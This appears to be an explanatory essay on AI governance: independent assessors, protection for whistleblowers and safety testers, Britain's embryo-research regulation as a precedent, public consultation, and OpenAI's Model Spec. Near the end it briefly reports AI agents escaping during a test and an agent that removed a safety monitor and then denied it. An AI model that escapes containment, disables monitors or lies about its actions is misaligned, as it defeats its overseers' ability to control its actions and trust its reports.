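Public funding gives researchers an alternative to company grants. With public computing power they can study open models in depth and repeat one another's experiments. But matching a frontier company's training runs would cost far more than any government has offered academics, so the newest models remain out of reach. Building a computing centre and training people to use it also takes years. Some public programmes include company money too. Kahl notes that the £27 million behind AISI's Alignment Project came from government, industry and philanthropy.

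Legal protection for researchers is a faster remedy. In 2024 more than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and report what they find. Companies worry that criminals would pose as testers, which is a reason to require testers to register and to report privately first. Whistleblowers also need protection from private contracts. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. The main drawback of protecting whistleblowers is that a company may respond by telling fewer employees about its problems, which could make the problems harder to fix.

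The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, makes the most detailed proposal for outside checks. Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for classified hacking tests and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These are nonprofit organisations that work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the part of MITRE that works on national security. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models.

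Liu acknowledges that another assessor adds time and expense, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and government contracts. Time could still be a problem. If the assessors needed 10 of the 30 days the government has with a model, the agencies would have to do their own work in the remaining 20 or start sharing it.

The centres would address company influence well but political influence poorly. The Defense Department would choose and pay them, so they might find it hard to contradict an administration that wanted good news, a danger CAISSI already faces. They would also depend on developers to volunteer their models, and would compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Congress could partly address these problems by funding the centres for several years at a time and requiring them to send their conclusions to the relevant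 committees in both chambers.

In the nuclear industry, which Robinson holds up as a model, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. It normally moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect. An AI regulator could do the same in companies' laboratories, probably with shorter postings. With each move, the regulator would lose someone who had learned how a particular company works, and the replacement would need months to catch up.

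## Whether collaboration can keep AGI development in line with society's values

Some supporters of collaboration hope it can also help decide what an AI model ought to do and how much danger the public should accept for its benefits, and keep AGI development in line with society's values. Inspections of an AI company's laboratory cannot settle these questions, although they can show what a model does and whether the company keeps its promises.

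### Two meanings of alignment

Alignment in the technical sense means that an AI system does what its developer intends, while in the wider sense it means that AI development serves ends a society would endorse.

A company could achieve technical alignment and still fail society. If it built an AGI that obeyed its chief executive in everything, its engineers would have succeeded, but few people would vote to give one executive millions of tireless workers who never refuse an order. Better technical alignment would make this worse, because a less obedient system might refuse to help rig an election. Technical alignment is still necessary, since a society that agrees on what it wants from AI gains little if the systems ignore instructions.

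It is hard to say what a society would endorse when its members disagree. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, not to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) draws on his suggestion that a fair procedure could produce them. People who lose a vote often accept the result if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. On this view, a society can endorse a rule even if many of its citizens would have written it differently.

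### Value judgments inside technical ones

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis, which would mean that researchers can't supply only the facts and leave the values to policymakers. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people demand far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

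In 2000 Heather Douglas, another philosopher, showed that these judgments come up throughout a study, not only at the end. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide which growths on liver slides counted as tumours, and other experts who reread the same slides got different totals. Counting borderline growths as tumours makes false alarms more likely but reduces the chance of missing a real danger. AI testers face much the same choice when a model gives a half-right answer to a question about a pathogen.

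Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. This is good advice for AI testers, even though they will have made some value judgments in estimating the probability. It also shows how much they leave for officials to decide.

Suppose testers report a 2% probability that a new model will cause serious harm. If the benefit of release arrives either way, release is justified when the probability multiplied by the harm is smaller than the benefit, or in other words when

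probability of harm < benefit ÷ harm

Two officials accept the 2% figure. One thinks the harm would be 30 times as large as the benefit, so she would accept any probability below 1 in 30, or about 3.3%, and she releases the model. Her colleague thinks the harm would be 100 times as large, so he would accept only a probability below 1%, and he holds the model back.

More testing would end their disagreement only if it moved the estimate below 1% or above 3.3%. If the estimate stayed between those figures, they could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about releasing it. Neither has made a technical mistake, so a panel of engineers has no special authority to say which is right.

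### The argument in five premises

The case that collaboration can keep AGI in line with society's values depends on five claims:

1. The choices that developers make embed values.
2. Companies that decide alone will not track society's values.
3. Public institutions can speak for those values.
4. Collaboration with researchers informs those institutions early enough to matter.
5. Technical means exist to carry out what the institutions decide.

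The argument needs all five to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third.

The claim that development choices embed values is the least disputable of these, and companies accept it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that what it means for a model to be "helpful and safe" depends on value-laden decisions, and that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make.

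The claim about companies is only partly true. They have commercial reasons to give customers models that behave acceptably, and they seem to do this fairly well. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts, then had one of the company's models rank the same answers according to its written rules. The people agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preference data may have influenced how it interpreted the rules.

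Companies have weaker reasons to respect society's values when the harm would fall on people who aren't their customers. Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose. If a disaster would cost the public 100 times what it gains from a release, but would cost the company only ten times its profit, the company gains on average whenever the chance of disaster is below 10%, while the public gains only when the chance is below 1%. The company's leaders may care about more than profit, and several AI companies adopted unusual structures to protect that concern. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and blockchains, reports that such structures have been vulnerable to pressure from the large stakeholders who control computing power and other necessities. Companies also influence the rules meant to correct their incentives.

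### A company's own statement of values

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is among the most detailed attempts by a company to state its values. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone a model's actions affect.

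Faithfulness is the foundation and resembles technical alignment. The model should work out what people want rather than just follow their words literally. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct the model within those, and users direct it within the limits that remain. The model should refuse to help a user with a bomb, whatever else it has been told. If a user asks for insults as a joke, it should generally oblige, because the rule against abuse is only a default.

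OpenAI wrote in March that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue on their own. If it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be making moral judgments on a vast scale. That worry is sensible, but the company still decides where the outer boundaries lie. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

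OpenAI's Model Spec lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what the company said it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. This is a serious weakness in a statement of values. Almost everyone favours both honesty and care, so people learn what a company believes only when it has to choose between them, for example when a frightened patient asks a model about the odds of survival.

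The Spec also covers only how models behave. OpenAI decides separately whether and how soon to train a more capable model, and how much risk to other people to accept. Even if the two officials agreed on the whole Spec, they could disagree about whether to release the model.

### How Britain settled the embryo question

The best evidence that a public institution can answer such questions comes from embryo research. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Scientists could now study human embryos in the laboratory, and no country had a law about it. In 1982 the British government asked a committee of 16 people to recommend one. Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, chaired it, and its most senior scientist was Anne McLaren, a biologist who studied early development. The others included doctors, a lawyer, a social worker and a theologian.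 Unlike the organisers of Asilomar, who had left ethics off their agenda, the committee had to consider ethics from the start.

*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs the Warnock committee's work from government files. On November 9, 1983, the members spent a whole day on embryo research. Their papers included a count of the letters that the government, members of Parliament and the committee had received. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. People who write letters are not a fair sample, and anti-abortion groups were campaigning hard, so nobody knew what most of the public thought.

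The committee agreed that when life begins was a matter of belief as much as science, and made progress by asking instead how much protection an embryo should have and until what point research could continue. A briefing paper, probably based on McLaren's work, described the stages of development. At about two weeks, a faint line called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. Until then, most of the cells are going to become the placenta and membranes, and the embryo can still split into identical twins. It also has no trace of a nervous system, so it cannot suffer.

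In December the members settled on 14 days. They could have drawn the line at several points in an embryo's development, but biology gave them no basis for choosing one. The committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, admitted later that there isn't really a point at which an embryo becomes special. Warnock had no objection to research at any stage, but recognised that public feeling required a limit. She wanted it set in days because anyone can count to 14, while scientists could always argue about a stage of development. She hoped for an answer that was "if not right then at least all right" to as many people as possible.

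Seven members dissented from parts of the recommendations on research. Three opposed any research on embryos, and four opposed creating embryos for research. Outside critics complained that "pre-embryo", the term supporters used for the first two weeks, was a convenient invention. They had a point, since the scientific advice that explained the biology also supplied the vocabulary that made research easier to accept. But the dissents suggest that members without scientific training did not simply defer to McLaren.

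### From a report to a criminal offence

The committee reported in 1984, and its proposal nearly failed. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have banned embryo research, but its supporters ran out of time to pass it. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, so scientists worked under supervision long before the law required it. Warnock and McLaren lobbied almost constantly. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research.

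The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act followed later that year. Warnock explained that the Act made it a criminal offence to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The Act also created a permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority.

According to *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, an American government report proposed the same 14-day limit in 1979, before the committee did, but it never became US law. The scientific case for the limit was therefore available to both countries. The committee and the six years of argument that followed its report probably explain much of why only Britain passed a statute, though American abortion politics would have made any such law harder to pass.

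For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 scientists reported that they had come close to 14 days, and the dispute over extending the limit became serious. Supporters of an extension want to study the following two weeks, which they call a "black box", to understand miscarriage and congenital disorders. The Dutch government's health advisers have recommended 28 days, the law firm Bristows reports. Britain's regulator made the same recommendation in 2024, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Only Parliament can change the British limit.

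In Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, Warnock argues that it is too soon to change the rule because the public needs more time to understand what researchers are doing. If legislators move a limit as soon as it starts to restrict anyone, people may reasonably doubt the next one too. But the limit was always a compromise, so it need not be permanent, and the knowledge gained by moving it could prevent a great deal of suffering. Both sides can at least argue in Parliament about a rule that everyone understands.

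AI companies are already close to many of the proposed limits, so legislators regulating AI would face this kind of pressure immediately. It would also be harder to tell whether a company has reached a limit than whether a date has passed. Outsiders can't easily measure a model's ability to evade monitoring, and a company that objects to a limit can dispute the measurement.

### Governments that speak for some people and not others

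The Warnock Committee advised an elected Parliament, which could reject its advice and answer to voters for doing so. Many governments don't answer to voters in this way. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Officials and engineers in China may collaborate very effectively to meet that requirement, but it's hard to know whether citizens endorse it, because they cannot vote out the government that wrote it. Closer collaboration would align AI with the values of the ruling party. Under an undemocratic government, the argument that collaboration keeps AI in line with society's values holds only for aims that nearly any population would share, such as preventing an engineered pandemic.

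Elected governments can also mistake their own views for society's. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. His supporters thought the order removed political bias, while his critics thought it imposed one. Whoever wins the next election inherits the power to shape what models say, so legislators have good reason to set broad limits and not regulate most of the opinions models express.

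Values also conflict between countries. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists PRISM, a 2024 project that collected feedback on AI models from people around the world and documented disagreement between cultures about how models should behave. Developers can accommodate much of this by adjusting what a model says about religion or sex in different places, but they can't adjust the risk of a catastrophe country by country. If one country accepts a 3% chance of disaster and its neighbour accepts only 1%, a release in the first country exposes both to the higher risk. Even if the first country made the decision democratically, the neighbour's citizens had no vote in it.

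Public opinion also shifts. If Parliament had passed the 1985 bill, Britain would have banned research that the Commons approved five years later by nearly two to one. Lawmakers who follow opinion too quickly may pass laws that don't last, but if they ignore it, they can no longer claim to speak for the public. The 1990 Act dealt with this reasonably well by fixing a few limits in law and giving the regulator power to license new techniques one at a time, usually after a public consultation.

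Public institutions can sometimes represent a society's values, but they don't do so automatically. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI policy, and it argues that officials are not really listening. Fewer than 1% of people in each country took part.

### Asking the public about AI

Several organisations have studied more systematically what people want from AI. The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI on *AI Risk Prioritization*, asking participants what mattered most in making AI safe. The participants firmly rejected a "Wild West" for AI and wanted regulation. In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* produced proposals on privacy, transparency and human control.

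| Exercise | Participants | Result | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Ranked priorities for AI safety | OpenAI, which promised to consider and respond |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Principles for an experimental model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of model answers | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
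| EPFL AI Center, 2025 | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | 20 proposals | Authorities with no duty to adopt them |

Anthropic's experiment is the most instructive because it used the participants' rules to train a model. Anthropic already used a written list of principles, called a constitution, to teach its models which of two answers to prefer. Huang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, asked a sample of American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that this kind of training couldn't implement, such as one telling the AI to report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

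To choose among the statements, the researchers used the votes to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose one group contains four-fifths of the participants, and 99% of that group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.59, which is below the cut-off of roughly 0.72 even though 91% of all participants agree with the statement.

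This protects minorities from being outvoted. It also removes the most divisive questions, which are the ones people most need a political process to settle.

The public's constitution had 75 principles, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), and about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version placed more emphasis on impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why scientists know it was real, while the other declined to answer.

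The experiment is good evidence that written values affect how a model behaves, and that ordinary people can write usable ones. It is much weaker evidence of public control, because the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, and Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from the experiment. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* says the results point towards a more democratic kind of alignment, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them, which fits the record better so far.

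OpenAI went a little further in 2025 by changing the Model Spec in response to its study. But its staff decided which proposals to adopt and did not check the final wording with participants. They had some reason to be cautious, since people who judge one answer at a time may not consider the effect of a model giving the same political message to millions. Still, a company that wants the public to consider such a problem could explain it and ask again.

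### What a citizens' assembly could decide

A citizens' assembly is meant to give people that explanation. Organisers select members at random to roughly reflect the population. The members hear from experts, deliberate for several days and make recommendations. According to the EPFL AI Center, the Swiss organisers started from 7,000 random addresses. Random selection isn't perfect, because people who agree to take part probably differ from those who ignore the invitation.

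Assemblies have the most influence when a government has committed to a next step. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendations, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the following year. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has now called for an assembly on AI, and that in June 2026 its vice chair was still urging the government to establish one. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends a permanent assembly on AI in Britain.

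*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, for a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, that would help slow development. It could represent people whose own governments don't represent them, and it would suit risks that cross borders. But no court or regulator would have to enforce its conclusions, and the only bodies able to make a company comply would be some of the governments it bypassed.

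*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that citizens’ assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility but shouldn't diagnose technical incidents, which takes specialised knowledge and may involve dangerous information. When OpenAI's agents escaped during a test in July, an assembly couldn't have worked out how they did it, but it could have said whether a company should be free to run such a test without telling anyone.

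A country that builds its own model could give the public a more direct role. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process in which citizens help write the model's constitution and keep revising it. The paper presents this as a starting point for discussion. A small country's model also might not replace the American and Chinese ones its citizens already use.

### Deciding early and carrying out the decision

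Britain passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, twelve years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF. AI companies would release many generations of models in that time. Public input on AI has also tended to come late in development. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also depends on who takes part at each stage, which decisions are open to them and how much their input counts. By that standard, asking people to rank a finished model's answers gives them little control, because the company has already decided what to build.

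However, officials can consult the public about values before they know everything about a model. In the release example, the testers' 2% figure might change every month, but people's views on how bad the harm would be probably change more slowly. An assembly could spend the spring considering how much risk of a mass-casualty accident is acceptable, and for what benefits. Parliament could vote on a limit in the summer, and testers could apply it to a model that didn't yet exist when the assembly met. Researchers would have to explain early on what kinds of harm are plausible. Collaboration could then inform the decision in time, but governments would have to plan it this way, and so far they mostly haven't.

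The last premise, that technical means exist to carry out what institutions decide, is the weakest for the most capable models. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before publishing the new version, the company disclosed a case in which an agent removed a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely their model followed its constitution. A company can't promise that its model will follow rules set by Parliament if it can't reliably make the model follow the company's own rules.

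Nobody has perfected methods for training AGI to respect human agency, but some policy decisions don't depend on them. For example, a legislature could require companies to wait before training a more capable system. Enforcing this would take inspectors, penalties and a way to find hidden data centres. That is difficult too, but governments have long experience of making companies wait, at least within their own borders.
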